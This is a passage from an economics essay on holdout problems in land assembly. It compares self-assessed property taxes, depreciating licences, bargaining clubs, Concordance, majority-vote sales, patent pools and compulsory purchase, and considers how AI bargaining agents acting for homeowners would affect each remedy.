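The 80% tax produces the most sales, but in some of them the buyer values the house less than the owner does. For example, a buyer who values it at $350,000 can take it from an owner who values it at $400,000. An owner whose minimum was $700,000 would risk the same kind of sale at any tax above 30%, so no single rate leads every owner to declare their true minimum. Weyl and Zhang find that a rate equal to the average chance of sale still comes close to giving property to whoever values it most.

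### Nine essential owners under the tax

In the earlier example of nine essential owners with minimum prices of zero, an owner who asks p while the others ask for Y in total now expects to receive

p(1 − p − Y) − τp

The best price now satisfies 1 − 2p − Y − τ = 0. All nine owners face the same condition, so each asks for (1 − τ)/10, and the project goes ahead with probability 0.1 + 0.9τ.

| Tax | Each asks | Chance of the project | Share of possible surplus lost |
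|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 2.5% | 0.098 | 0.12 | 77% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.19 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.55 | 20% |

A modest tax weakens holdouts but doesn't end them. The rate must reach about 44% to bring the nine owners' total asking price down to what a sole owner would ask with no tax. The surplus recovers faster than the number of projects because the most valuable projects go ahead first.

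The tax has a larger effect on a long street. With a hundred owners, the chance that the project goes ahead is about 1% without the tax and 11% with a 10% tax. In Cournot's model, the chance collapses as the number of owners grows, but with the tax it never falls below the tax rate, here 10%.

But the right tax rate is hard to find when there are many owners. One price among a hundred barely changes the total, so each owner treats the chance of a sale as fixed. Owners want to declare a higher price if that chance is above the tax rate and a lower price if it is below. Posner and Weyl concede this in a footnote about shareholders in a takeover. They write that where each seller is unlikely to affect the result, the tax would need such fine tuning that it is "unlikely to be very effective in practice", and they prefer a form of voting. Yet they also imagine a developer drawing a shape on a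 map, reading off the total price of the land inside it and buying all of it, and conclude that this would solve the holdout problem. The footnote seems more accurate for a street of a hundred houses.

A tax rate that works well on one street may do harm on another. Suppose the nine owners' minimum prices add up to 0.60 instead of zero. The right tax is then 40%. At 50%, each owner declares 0.057 for a plot worth 0.067 to them, and a buyer who values the site at 0.55 can take it for 0.51, which destroys value because the site is worth 0.60 to its owners.

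These rates apply to a single chance to buy, but owners pay property tax every year. If a suitable developer turns up in only one year out of twenty, an owner who always declares the same price pays tax on it twenty times for each chance to sell. If we treat each year separately, a 2.5% annual tax then affects owners' prices as much as the 50% tax in the table. The two taxes are equivalent only if owners can't wait until the developer appears to raise their prices.

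### What happened in Taiwan

Weyl and Zhang trace similar rules to ancient Rome and describe Taiwan's as the largest recent trial they know of. The Taiwanese trial followed a proposal by Sun Yat-sen, the founder of modern China. Owners declared the value of their land, but only the government could force them to sell at that price.

The legal scholar Yun-chien Chang studied the scheme's results in a 2012 article. Posner and Weyl cite it as finding that the scheme failed because a forced sale was so unlikely that owners had a strong incentive to declare too low a value. In *"Big data" and takings compensation in Taiwan*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Chang writes that this study and an earlier one showed that owners were systematically under-compensated.

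The formula predicts this. Suppose the government takes one plot in a thousand each year and the tax is 1%. An owner who adds $100,000 to the declaration gains $100 a year on average but pays $1,000 more in tax. Declaring a low price also does little to raise the chance of losing the plot, since a government building a road takes the plots on the route, not the cheapest in the district.

We can therefore learn more from Taiwan about low declarations than about holdouts, because private developers could not buy at the declared prices. Opening the register to everyone would probably have discouraged low declarations. Buyers' agents could search it continuously, so a house would not stay listed at half its market price for long.

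Posner and Weyl also suggest that people don't take a very small risk seriously, or can't work out what to declare in response. An AI agent could easily do the arithmetic, but where the chance of a sale is below the tax rate, more accurate arithmetic would only make the owner more likely to declare too low a price. According to a review on The Volokh Conspiracy, Chang has since come to favour compensation based on market value, with bonuses for people such as long-standing residents.

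### How large are the gains?

Weyl and Zhang estimated the best tax rate with a model in which owners invest in an asset and new buyers keep arriving, matched loosely to markets for durable assets. In this model, a tax of about 2.5% a year, half the rate at which such assets now change hands, came close to the best balance between putting assets to better use and weakening owners' incentive to invest in them. It raised the value the assets created by about 4%. Posner and Weyl's draft, written four months earlier and based on a previous version of the model, gives 5% to 10% a year for assets such as houses, so the best rate is quite uncertain.

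The later version, Weyl and Zhang's *Depreciating Licenses* (2021), replaces declared prices with auctions. It is about public resources such as fishing rights and radio frequencies, where short and long licences both cause problems. *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, by Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, reports industry complaints that three years is too short to recoup some investments in wireless networks, while long licences have held up valuable changes of use.

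A depreciating licence never expires, but its holder has to buy back a share of it at regular auctions. Suppose the share is 10%. If the holder bids $600,000 and the only rival bids $500,000, the holder keeps the licence and pays 10% of the rival's bid, or $50,000. If the rival bids more than $600,000, it buys the licence for $600,000, and $540,000 of that goes to the holder and $60,000 to the government.

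A holder who keeps the licence pays a fee based on the rival's bid, so a high bid costs less than a high declaration does under the tax. At a rate of 60%, the owner in the earlier example, whose minimum is $400,000, bids about $571,000 in the auction but declares an honest $400,000 under the tax. At 80%, the owner still bids $500,000, while the declaration under the tax falls to $300,000, which is below the owner's minimum. The auction is therefore a weaker remedy, but it is safer if the government sets the rate too high.

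In the 2021 paper's numerical example, the best rate is 34% per auction and the gain is about 2%, though Weyl and Zhang present both figures only as illustrations. More importantly for our street, their model has a single asset, and they note that it leaves out holdouts among owners of complementary assets, such as land and radio licences. The gains of 2% and 4% come from moving one asset at a time to a better user, so they don't measure how many blocked projects the rule would save.

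The rule of thumb also works badly for essential parts. It sets the tax according to how often a type of asset changes hands, but number 7 was an ordinary house until the developer arrived, so nobody could have put it in a special tax band for essential parcels in advance.

### Investment, homes and cash

An owner who improves a property has to declare a higher value and pay more tax, or risk losing the improvement to a buyer. In one of Posner and Weyl's examples, spending $75,000 would raise an asset's value by $100,000. With a 30% tax the owner would keep only $70,000 of that increase, less than the improvement costs, and so doesn't invest. With a 10% tax the owner would keep $90,000 and does invest.

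They argue for a low rate because it brings much of the benefit for little of the harm. If the ideal rate for honest pricing is 30%, a 10% tax removes about a third of the excess in the price. The loss from overpricing grows with the square of the excess, so it falls to about four-ninths of its level without the tax. The damage to investment grows with the square of the tax, so a 10% tax does only about a ninth of the harm of a 30% tax.

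These schemes discourage an investment more the longer it takes to pay off. Under a depreciating licence, the holder pays a higher fee at every auction between making the investment and seeing the return. At a yearly rate of 2.5%, an investment that pays off in ten years is worth about 76% as much to the holder as it should be, and at 10%, about 31%. Posner and Weyl would let owners deduct improvements from the tax and would use sensors and street photographs to check the claims. That might work for a new roof, but the government would have to judge what each improvement was worth, which self-assessment was meant to avoid.

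Critics object most fiercely to letting a stranger buy your home without asking. Fennell (2019), in *Property Attachments*, objects that everyone's belongings would be "perpetually on the block". She has also criticized the existing system, and *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2025), which defends that system, treats her earlier work as the most forceful case against owners' permanent veto over sales. A reviewer for the Cato Institute calls the forced sale "horrific" and adds that most homes have close substitutes, so their owners have little monopoly power.

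Posner and Weyl reply that families could have several months to move out, and that anyone who cares deeply about a home can protect it by declaring a high value. They also doubt that such attachments are very common. But the more a household values its home, the more tax it must pay to protect it. If the household at number 7 truly wouldn't sell for less than $1.6 million, an honest declaration costs it $40,000 a year at 2.5%, compared with $12,500 for neighbours whose minimum is $500,000. Over twenty years, it pays $550,000 more than each neighbour to keep its home.

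A holdout who declares the same value might need to maintain it for only a few months, until the developer pays or gives up. The tax therefore falls more heavily on an owner who sincerely refuses to sell than on the holdout it is meant to deter.

The family also has to find the $40,000 in cash. Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) grants that the rule reduces holdouts but says it forces people to value their property at what they would be willing to pay for it, which may be much less than what they would accept to sell it. A retired couple might turn down $1.6 million for their house but have far too little income to pay tax on that sum.

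Posner and Weyl answer that the tax would make houses much cheaper. If a 10% tax cut prices by two-thirds, the yearly bill would be little more than 3% of what the house costs today. This would help people who haven't bought yet, but existing owners would lose much of their wealth, and Posner and Weyl leave it to politics to decide how to compensate them. They also suggest insurance, under which a firm pays the tax in return for part of the gain if the house sells. But a household whose insurer pays the tax has little reason to declare a low value, so the insurer would need some control over the declared value.

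### Buyers who go after one parcel

The duty to sell also helps buyers who want to become holdouts. Suppose all ten households on our street honestly declare $500,000, and a speculator hears about the project before the developer has bought anything. The speculator buys number 7 for $500,000 and declares $1.4 million. The street now costs the developer $5.9 million and is still worth $6 million, so the developer pays. The speculator makes $900,000 before tax, although none of the original households was holding out, and a full year's tax on the new price would be only $35,000.

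If a developer buys the ten houses one at a time instead of all at once, the remaining owners can behave like the speculator. Posner and Weyl discuss a collector who owns the three panels of a painting and lists them separately. Once a buyer has taken one panel, the collector knows the buyer almost certainly wants the others and can raise their prices. Posner and Weyl accept that the tax would do little to prevent this, since the chance of a sale is then far above the tax rate. They propose that the collector list the panels as one item, but ten households with separate houses can't do that unless they first agree to sell as a group.

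### Krier's fee on very high claims

Krier would apply the tax only to people who habitually name extreme prices. They would either lose voting weight in the neighbourhood's decisions or pay an "option fee", a regular charge set as a percentage of the price they claim. Someone who says a house is worth $10 million in order to block a development would owe tax on that amount, which at 2.5% is $250,000 a year.

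Most owners would pay nothing, which avoids many of the objections to a general tax. The fee would probably deter a lone owner who wants to stop a project by making a ridiculous claim and expects the dispute to last for years. But in the example with nine owners, nobody makes a ridiculous claim, so a fee that starts at very high prices doesn't change their incentives.

Somebody also has to decide where "very high" begins. If the fee starts at twice the market price, a faithful agent can ask for just under that and pay nothing, while the household that sincerely needs $1.6 million has to pay.

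Krier's other safeguard would make anyone who vetoes a project reimburse the people who lose by the veto. Krier means the wider public, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents, but we can apply the rule to the street. At $550,000 a house, the nine other households and the developer would gain $950,000 in total. If number 7's minimum is $500,000, the household sells, because it gains $50,000 by selling and would have to pay $950,000 to block the sale. If its minimum is $1.6 million, selling would leave it $1.05 million worse off, so it pays the $950,000 and stays.

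Both decisions are efficient, but the sincere refuser has paid almost a million dollars to stay in its own home. The rule also depends on an honest figure for the loss, and a developer who expects reimbursement has a reason to exaggerate how much the project was worth.

### When agents wait for the developer before raising the price

Declaring a price for everything you own, and keeping it up to date, would be tedious for a person. Posner and Weyl expected software to suggest values and let owners change them at any time, with the tax building up continuously. An AI agent could do this very well by following local sales, estimating the chance of an offer, and keeping the declaration at the price that was best for its principal.

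The same ability makes the tax ineffective. The agent can declare a price near the market price for most of the year, then raise it when it notices a planning application or finds that someone has been surveying the street. Going from $500,000 to $750,000 for one month costs about $520 in extra tax at 2.5% a year. If the nine owners in the earlier example pay tax on their high prices only in the month of the sale, they face a rate of about 0.2%, and the chance that the project goes ahead is still barely above 0.10.

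*The protection of property rights through compensation* reports that in Taiwan the assessed values used for property tax are well below market value, and that officials deliberately raise them shortly before they expropriate land. They do this to compensate owners better, but a household's agent could use the same timing to hold out, by declaring a low value and raising it shortly before a sale.

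Posner and Weyl recognised part of the problem, which is that buyers usually want to inspect a property first and the owner might raise the price in the meantime. They would let a buyer freeze a price for a fee of perhaps 1%. On our street the developer could freeze all ten prices for $50,000. If its agent froze them all at once, the households' agents would have no time to react. But the plan would have to stay secret until then, and a developer may need to talk to architects, banks and planning officials before it knows whether the street is worth buying.

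They also propose a lock-in period, mainly to protect owners from having to move suddenly. Owners could choose to stay for up to a year or two, during which they could raise their price but not lower it. A buyer could claim the house at the current price at any time but could not take possession until the period ended, and the owner would keep paying the tax until then.

This makes a price rise more expensive, because the owner can't reverse it a month later. But the lock-in would have to be very long to stop a holdout. Suppose an owner has declared the true minimum price and is considering a higher one. Selling at the minimum would bring no surplus, so the owner loses nothing if the higher price drives the developer away. Let q be the chance that the developer pays the higher price and L the length of the lock-in in years. Each extra dollar on the price brings in q on average and costs τL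 in tax, so the rise is worthwhile whenever

q > τL

With a tax of 2.5% and a lock-in of two years, the owner will raise the price if there is more than a 5% chance that the developer will pay it. To deter an owner who thinks the chance is 50%, the lock-in would have to last twenty years, or five years with a tax of 10%.

A waiting period for price rises would work better. Owners could lower their prices immediately, but an increase would take effect only after, say, a year, and until then anyone could buy at the old price. The wait has to be longer than the time between the first sign of a project and the purchase. A few months might be enough for a private developer whose agent can buy ten houses at once. The wait would have to be more than three years if a government debates the route of a road in public for three years.

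Owners who want a high price when a developer arrives would then have to declare it, and pay tax on it, in every year before that. If developers come one year in twenty, the 2.5% annual tax again works like a 50% tax, and the chance that the project goes ahead in the nine-owner example rises from 0.10 to 0.55. The chance would rise less where agents can see a project coming. Next to a planned railway station, for example, the chance of a developer arriving might be one in four each year. The same tax would then work like a 10% tax, and the chance that the project goes ahead would be only 0.19.

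The waiting period must also apply to anyone who buys the house. Otherwise an owner could sell it to a relative, who would declare a new price the same day. Extending the waiting period to buyers would also stop the speculator, who would have to offer number 7 to the developer at the $500,000 just paid for it. But a family that buys a house for $500,000 because it is worth $600,000 to them could be forced to sell it a week later for what they paid.

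Existing owners would face a similar risk whenever their circumstances changed. The register could let a household raise its declared value immediately after putting in a new kitchen, since it can show the bills. A family whose daughter has just started at a nearby school may also need more money to move than before, but its agent can't prove how much more, and any holdout could make the same claim.

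## Group sales, majority votes and compulsory purchase

A tax on declared prices still leaves each owner to choose a price alone. Under the remedies in this section, the owners instead sell as a group or vote, or the state decides for them. An ideal rule would make honesty each owner's best policy, complete every efficient project, need no outside money, and never make an owner sell for less than their minimum price, but no rule can do all four.

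### The price of honesty

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism comes closest. Suppose a site is worth 120 to a developer, and its three parcels are worth 20 each to their owners. The developer and the owners each report a value privately, and the sale goes ahead if the developer's figure is at least the sum of the owners' figures. Each owner then receives the developer's value minus the other two owners' reports (120 − 40 = 80), and the developer pays the sum of the owners' reports (60).

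As in the earlier case of one buyer and one seller, nobody can improve their own price by misreporting. An owner who claims 90 instead of 20 only stops the sale and loses the 60 they would have gained.

But the owners receive 240 and the developer pays 60, so somebody else has to supply the other 180. The deficit arises because each of the four parties gains 60, the whole surplus, when there is only one surplus to share. With n owners, the deficit is n times the surplus. On our street of ten houses, a project that creates $1 million of value would need $10 million of outside money.

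A fixed entry fee of 45 from each of the four parties would cover the deficit and still leave everyone 15 ahead. But the fee has to be the same whatever a party reports, or it would give them a reason to lie. If the site turned out to be worth only 70 to the developer, each party would gain 10 from the sale but end up 35 worse off after the fee. Some owners would therefore refuse to take part unless the law made them.

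Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a similar result for one buyer and one seller. *Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2018) extends it to land assembly with any number of owners. It shows that, under mild conditions, no rule can meet all four requirements if honesty has to be each party's best choice whatever the others report. Every scheme below therefore relaxes at least one of the four requirements or the condition on honesty.

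### Krier's bargaining club

Krier proposes that homeowners pool their agents in a voluntary club. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that this makes honesty the best policy. Inflating a figure might prevent the deal, and it wouldn't raise the household's own payment, because everyone receives "the common clearing price" if the deal goes through.

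Whether that is true depends on how the software sets the common price. In an ordinary market, a seller who asks too much is left out, and the price the others receive depends on other people's figures. On our street the developer needs every house, so the club can't leave anyone out. Every owner has to accept the common price, so the household with the highest entry sets it. If all three owners in the example enter 20, the club asks for 60. If one of them enters 30, the club asks for 90, the developer still buys, and the owner who padded their figure receives 30 instead of 20.

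This rule also blocks good deals when everyone is honest. Suppose the three parcels are worth 5, 10 and 45 to their owners. The minimum prices still add up to 60, but at a common price of 45 the developer would have to pay 135, so it walks away.

Even so, a club like this would be much better than separate demands. In the earlier example with nine owners, whose minimum prices are zero, an owner who raises a common price by one unit raises the total by nine. Each owner therefore prefers the price a sole owner would choose, and the chance of a sale rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The owners still pad their figures, but much less. If they all honestly reported zero, every sale would go ahead.

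Getting everyone to join is harder. If eight owners form a club and the ninth stays out, the club and the outsider bargain like two owners, each asking for 0.33. The outsider expects to receive 0.11, compared with only 0.028 as a ninth member. In this model, leaving is profitable whatever the size of the club, so a voluntary club would break up.

The owners could agree that the club exists only if all nine join. A single refusal would then return everyone to separate bargaining, where each expects 0.01, so each owner would do better to join. But the threat to give up the club is hard to believe, because the other eight would rather carry on without the ninth, since a club of eight brings each member 0.014. AI agents could make the threat believable by signing a contract that creates the club only if all nine sign and forbids any smaller one.

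People have formed such groups without software. Reason's *All or Nothing at All* (1989) describes homeowners in Illinois who sold their lots to a commercial developer as a single tract. Their lawyer estimated that each received about five times what the house would have fetched alone. Neighbours who were keen to sell had collected binding commitments to sell at a certain price from those who were less keen. Because the price was already set, a reluctant neighbour could accept or refuse it but had less opportunity to name another. The article's examples don't show how many such attempts failed, since successful sales are the ones that get reported.

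### Shares fixed in advance

Krier's argument for honesty holds if the club fixes each owner's share of the money before anyone enters a figure. Suppose the three owners split any price equally and the developer bids 120. Each owner receives 40 if the sale happens, whatever figure they enter. The club sells only if no owner's figure is above 40, so an owner whose parcel is worth 20 has no reason to claim more.

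Keeping owners honest in this way means that some good deals fail. If the parcels are worth 5, 10 and 45 to their owners, the third owner refuses an equal share of 40, and the refusal loses a surplus of 60. The developer would have to bid 135 for all three to accept. Shares of one-twelfth, one-sixth and three-quarters would have allowed a sale at 60, but choosing them requires knowing each owner's minimum price.

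Grossman and colleagues build this rule into an auction. Several developers bid for the whole site, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so they can safely bid honestly too. The site sells if every owner's fixed share of that payment covers their stated minimum. Owners must take part and name a minimum price, but nobody who reports honestly can end up worse off. Grossman and colleagues prove that no other rule produces more total welfare while keeping honesty, self-financing and consent and satisfying some regularity conditions.

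The best rule of this kind can still perform badly. On the earlier street of ten houses, each household's minimum is $400,000 or $600,000 with equal probability, and the developer can pay $550,000 a house. With equal shares, a single household with the high minimum stops the sale, so the sale succeeds about once in a thousand times. The best voluntary rule in that example succeeded 49% of the time. But that rule pays households different amounts depending on their claims and, unlike Grossman and colleagues' auction, requires its designer to know how likely each minimum price is.

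Agents could rescue some failed sales by arranging payments between neighbours. In the example with 5, 10 and 45, the first two owners would gain 35 and 30 from the sale, so they could easily pay the third an extra 10. Krier expects residents to bargain with holdouts in this way. But once such payments are common, an owner whose parcel is worth 20 has a reason to enter 45 and wait for a payment. Grossman and colleagues prove that no group of owners can gain by misreporting together, but their proof doesn't cover payments within the group.

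The developers' agents could also cheat. Suppose one developer values the site at 130 and the only rival values it at 120. If the rival agrees to bid 60 in return for a payment, the price falls from 120 to 60, and three owners whose parcels are worth 20 each get no surplus.

Better shares would save more deals without side payments. An agent that knows its household well could probably predict how attached the family is to its home. But if that prediction determines the family's share, a loyal agent will make the prediction as high as it can. So the shares have to be based on facts the owners can't easily influence, such as floor area or an old tax assessment.

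### A tax on owners who sway the decision

Kominers and Weyl keep the fixed shares but remove the individual veto. In their scheme, Concordance, the site sells whenever the bid is at least the sum of the owners' reported minimums. With parcels worth 5, 10 and 45, a bid of 120 exceeds the total of 60, so the sale goes ahead and each owner receives 40.

The third owner loses 5 and could try to stop the sale by claiming 110. To prevent this, the simplest version of Concordance taxes any owner whose report changes the decision. The tax is the difference between the other owners' total shares of the bid and their total reports. Their shares come to 80 and their reports to 15, so the third owner would pay 65 to avoid a loss of 5. The owner does better by reporting 45 and accepting the 40.

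If the third parcel were worth 110 to its owner, the minimum prices would add up to 125 and the site shouldn't sell for 120. The owner would then report 110, pay 65 and keep the parcel, for a net value of 45, which is slightly better than selling it for 40. Reporting the true value is the owner's best choice in both cases, but under Concordance one owner who sincerely refused has to sell at a loss and another has to pay 65 to stay.

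The scheme works best with many owners, which is where voluntary bargaining does worst. On the street where each household's minimum is $400,000 or $600,000, the minimums of a hundred households add up to a fairly predictable total. If the households report honestly, a developer who can pay $550,000 a house does best to offer $510,000, and about 86% of sales go through, compared with less than 2% under the best voluntary rule. But nearly half of the households that sell have a minimum of $600,000, and each of those households loses $90,000 even before any tax.

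The tax money is also a problem, because refunding owners what they paid would stop the tax from deterring anyone. Kominers and Weyl designed a refund that doesn't affect anyone's incentives, but it returns nothing if all the shares are equal.

Owners can also cheat easily. Suppose the third owner, whose parcel is worth 45, transfers half of it to a relative, and each of them claims that their half is worth 200. Either claim alone would block the sale, so neither person changes the decision or pays the tax. They keep the parcel without paying anything, and the surplus of 60 is lost. Two neighbours who both want to stay can do the same, and loyal agents could find each other and agree to it within seconds. A register of true owners would stop people from splitting their own holdings, but it would not stop neighbours from colluding.

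Kominers and Weyl describe other versions that may resist collusion better. In one, owners put down cash for or against the sale, and the side with more cash wins. Whichever side wins, the cash each owner put down goes to the other owners. Kominers and Weyl hesitate to recommend this version, partly because owners would have to do complicated calculations to decide how much to put down. AI agents could do those calculations. But nobody yet knows what would happen if every owner calculated well, so it would make sense to test this version with agents before using it to sell anyone's house.

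### Majority votes

A vote is much simpler. The developer makes an offer, the owners know their shares, and the site sells if enough of them vote yes. Owners have no reason to vote dishonestly on a final offer, since a yes vote can only help bring about a sale they want.

A vote counts only how many owners gain, not how much they gain or lose. The table compares three rules for the parcels worth 5, 10 and 45, with equal shares. A sale at 120 is efficient. A sale at 40 would destroy value, because the site is worth only 50 to the developer making that bid and 60 to the current owners.

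| Rule | Bid of 120 | Bid of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Every owner must accept | No sale | No sale |
| Concordance | Sale | No sale, but the third owner pays a tax of 11.7 |
| Two votes out of three | Sale | Sale, and the third owner gets 13.3 |

Majorities can also block good projects. If three owners' minimum prices are 10, 45 and 45, two of them will turn down a bid of 120 split equally, although the minimum prices add up to only 100.

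Kominers and Weyl rank these rules by the share of owners who must agree. A requirement of 100% protects every owner but brings back the holdout problem, while compulsory purchase amounts to a requirement of 0%. A threshold somewhere in between would approve most of the good sales and few of the bad ones. The right threshold depends on how unevenly the owners' minimum prices are spread, which, again, nobody knows.

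In *Land Assembly Districts*, Heller and Hills (2008) propose replacing much of compulsory purchase in the United States with votes. The law would give a neighbourhood a structure like that of a block of flats with shared ownership, and the neighbours would vote on whether to sell. They would share in a project's profits and could together veto one they thought wasn't worth it. This is clearly better for a neighbourhood that would otherwise lose its land at a price set by the state, but worse for an owner who would otherwise have had an individual veto.

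The idea of partial consent is old. Kominers and Weyl cite a historian's argument that Britain industrialised before France largely because British land projects needed the consent of only four-fifths of the owners. Several dozen countries have used a related method called land readjustment, in which owners pool their plots and receive new ones after the boundaries are redrawn. The Cato Institute's *Reassembling Fragmented Land* traces it from Frankfurt at the start of the twentieth century to the postwar rebuilding of cities in Japan, Korea and Taiwan.

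In Singapore, owners can sell a whole block of flats by majority vote. Most private developments have needed 80% consent, but in September 2026 Parliament lowered the threshold for older developments (Ng, 2026, *Lower collective sale thresholds address upkeep cost of old properties, facilitate renewal*). The table shows the threshold for each age, as listed by 99.co (2026), and what that threshold would mean for a development of 100 flats with one vote each.

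| Age of the development | Consent needed | Owners who can block a sale together | Most separate groups that could each block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 90% | 11 | 9 |
| 10 to 39 years | 80% | 21 | 4 |
| 40 to 59 years | 70% | 31 | 3 |
| 60 years or more | 65% | 36 | 2 |

Under any of these rules, a lone owner who demands extra money can be outvoted, so a loyal agent acting alone has little to gain from holding out. But agents are good at finding allies, and eleven owners in a new development could instruct theirs to vote as a group and withhold consent until the owners received a larger share. If nine such groups formed, they would be in the same position as the nine owners in Cournot's model. Lower thresholds leave room for fewer blocking groups, so the case for lower thresholds becomes stronger if agents make such groups easy to organise.

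A lower threshold doesn't help when most owners don't want to sell. Laguna Park, an estate with outdated wiring, old lifts and leaks, got less than 50% support in its fifth attempt at a sale (Leong, 2026, *En bloc reforms welcomed, but concerns raised over timeline*). Some of the owners who didn't support the sale may have hoped for a better price, but a few holdouts can't explain support that low. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Proposed lower consent thresholds could revive en bloc market, but boom unlikely* (2026) expect the reform to bring back some sales but not start a boom.

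The reform also gives organisers six months to collect signatures, which some owners and property agents think is too short. AI agents could collect them in an afternoon. That would help where owners are hard to reach, but elderly residents might be outvoted before they had worked out where they could afford to live. In *Speech by Andre Low On Land Titles (Strata) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition politician Andre Low (2026) supported lower thresholds in principle but pointed out that they let a smaller majority force unwilling owners to sell their homes.

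Governments that can't repay their debts face the same problem with bondholders. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93% of the bonds eventually accepted large losses. Some of the others sued in New York and won a much better settlement in 2016. Many newer government bonds contain collective action clauses, which let a large majority, often 75%, accept new terms on behalf of everyone. When Argentina restructured again in 2020, holders of about 93% agreed, and the clauses raised the share of bonds exchanged to about 99%. An investor can still try to buy enough of one bond issue to block the vote on it, so some newer clauses count votes across several issues together.

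Bondholders lose only money when the majority overrules them, and each bond in an issue is worth about the same to anyone who holds it. A majority vote is therefore a better guide to what the whole group gains than it is among homeowners on a street, where a lifelong resident may be more attached to their home than someone who moved in last year.

When owners decide by vote, a developer's agent can also estimate every household's minimum price and make the lowest offer that wins enough votes, or pay a few wavering owners separately. Kominers and Weyl see considerable scope for buying votes. They also warn that a buyer who influences how the shares are set may gain by directing them to the owners who value their property least. Publishing every payment the developer makes to an owner would make both tactics harder.

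### Patent pools and the antitrust concern

Patent owners can also sell as a group by forming a patent pool, which licenses their patents together for one fee. If a product needs all of the patents, the pool follows Cournot's recommendation for copper and zinc. Its fee can be lower than the separate fees combined while the owners earn more.

Competition authorities normally try to stop sellers from agreeing on prices, with good reason when the products are substitutes. Suppose two patents cover interchangeable methods, and a manufacturer needs only one of them. Separate owners would undercut each other until the fee was close to zero. In our earlier model, they could instead form a pool and charge 0.50, losing half of the sales. Pooling thus raises the price of substitutes, although it lowers the price of complements. Kominers and Weyl note that an authority should therefore discourage mergers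 between rivals and encourage them between owners of complementary parts.

It isn't always obvious whether a pool's patents are interchangeable or all needed, so one safeguard is to let each member keep licensing its own patent separately. A customer who needs only one of two interchangeable patents can then buy it for less than the pool's fee, which stops the pool from keeping the price up. Customers who need every patent still buy from the pool, because the separate fees would add up to more.

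Patent pools have the same membership problem as Krier's club. The owner of an essential patent can earn more by staying outside and charging its own fee, and a loyal agent will notice this. Agents could make pools easier to set up by checking which patents a product really needs and quickly signing up all the owners at once, but that speed would also help rivals form a cartel.

Clubs of homeowners raise this concern too. A club on our street lowers the total price, because the developer needs all ten houses. If the developer could build equally well on the next street, a club that covered both streets would end the competition between them and raise the price. Agents from one provider might represent households on both streets. An authority could allow agents to agree on a joint price within a site but forbid them to exchange prices between sites. That rule would be hard to enforce on software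 that shares its owners' data.

### Compulsory purchase

The state can also take the land and pay for it. The United States Constitution allows the government to take private property "for public use" in return for "just compensation", a power that Americans call eminent domain. An expert usually estimates the market value, and the owner has to accept it, so holding out is impossible however many owners there are.

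But compensation at market value usually underpays owners. Suppose the three parcels worth 20 each to their owners have a market value of 12 each. The state can take all three for 36. If the project is worth 120, it creates a surplus of 60, but each owner loses 8. If the project is worth only 50, it still looks profitable to the state because 50 is more than 36, but it destroys 10 in value because the parcels are worth 60 to their owners.

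The state could pay a premium above market value. In this example, an extra two-thirds would fully compensate the owners and stop the bad project. Grossman and colleagues accept that some premium is justified but ask how large it should be, because outsiders can't observe how attached an owner is to a property. A premium based on what owners say they need would give every agent a reason to exaggerate. A flat premium will pay too little to a family born in the house and too much to a neighboring landlord who is less attached to the property.

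Compulsory purchase also attracts people who want other people's land cheaply. In the 1980s, Detroit took a large area of land, paid its owners the market price and resold it at a low price to General Motors for a car factory. New London, Connecticut, did something similar for private developers. The Supreme Court approved New London's taking in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), and the decision set off "a storm of protest", as Nelson and Norcross write in *Moving Past Kelo*. Many states then restricted such takings, and Kominers and Weyl observe that this brought the holdout problem back. A developer who expects the state to take the land also gains if the valuation is too low, and so has a reason to influence it.

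The threat of a forced sale also changes private bargaining. If the family at number 7 knows that the state can take its home for $420,000, its faithful agent will accept $430,000, even though the home is worth $500,000 to the family. The sale will look voluntary, and nobody will be able to tell from the records that the family lost $70,000.

AI agents would help owners who can't afford a lawyer. An agent could check the valuation against recent sales, find mistakes and file an appeal at almost no cost. But the other side would have an agent too. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, forced sales reduced the losses from delay, but fighting over the price used up the savings. If agents make arguments cheaper to produce, the parties may produce more of them instead of spending less, which would also give the courts more to read.

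A milder measure is to tax owners who turn down an offer. In an experiment by DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, described in *Holdout Problem (Land Assembly)*, rejecting an offer raised the owner's taxable value to match it. Sellers held out as often as before but for smaller amounts, and the number of successful purchases rose by 58%. Unlike self-assessed valuation, this rule costs owners nothing until a buyer arrives, and nobody has to sell. But it also taxes owners who sincerely don't want to sell, not only those holding out for more money. A developer's agent could also make a high offer it never meant to honour, just to raise a household's tax and wear it down, so the rule would have to count only offers that bind the developer if the owner accepts.

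## Changing what the agents are instructed to do

Taxes, votes and forced sales change what an owner gets by refusing, but the agent still serves its principal as well as it can under whatever rules apply. An agent maker or a legislature could instead limit how agents advocate. It could forbid them to lie about the lowest price their principal would accept, forbid them to commit to refusing offers above that price, or tell them to give some weight to what other people gain and lose.

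### What each limit would do to a holdout

A ban on lying doesn't stop an agent from asking for more than its client's minimum. If the family at number 7 would sell for $500,000, its agent can ask for $750,000 without saying anything about that minimum. In the earlier example, the nine essential owners had nothing to lie about, and nine-tenths of the sales still failed.

A ban on lying would help more where minimum prices are private. On the street where each household's minimum is either $400,000 or $600,000, the developer could ask every agent for its household's figure. Agents for the high-minimum households would willingly answer. The others could only decline, which would reveal that their households' minimum is $400,000. If the developer could rely on the answers, this would work as well as letting households prove their figures. But the ban applies only to agents, so a household could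 give its agent a false figure, which the agent would repeat believing it was true.

A ban on commitments would stop an agent from locking itself into a refusal. In the earlier example of two tough mandates, each agent asked for 40 when the surplus was only 60, and the deal failed. Without fixed mandates, the developer could reply by offering 25 each, and both agents would be free to accept. The ban would have to cover only commitments to refuse, because options and contingent contracts work by committing owners to sell.

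It would also leave the last seller's advantage intact, since the third owner in the three-parcel example needs no commitment to get 70. An agent can also turn down a good offer because it expects a better one later. A stricter rule could make agents accept any offer above the minimum price. But a developer who knew about the rule would start low and raise the offer gradually, leaving the owners with almost none of the gain.

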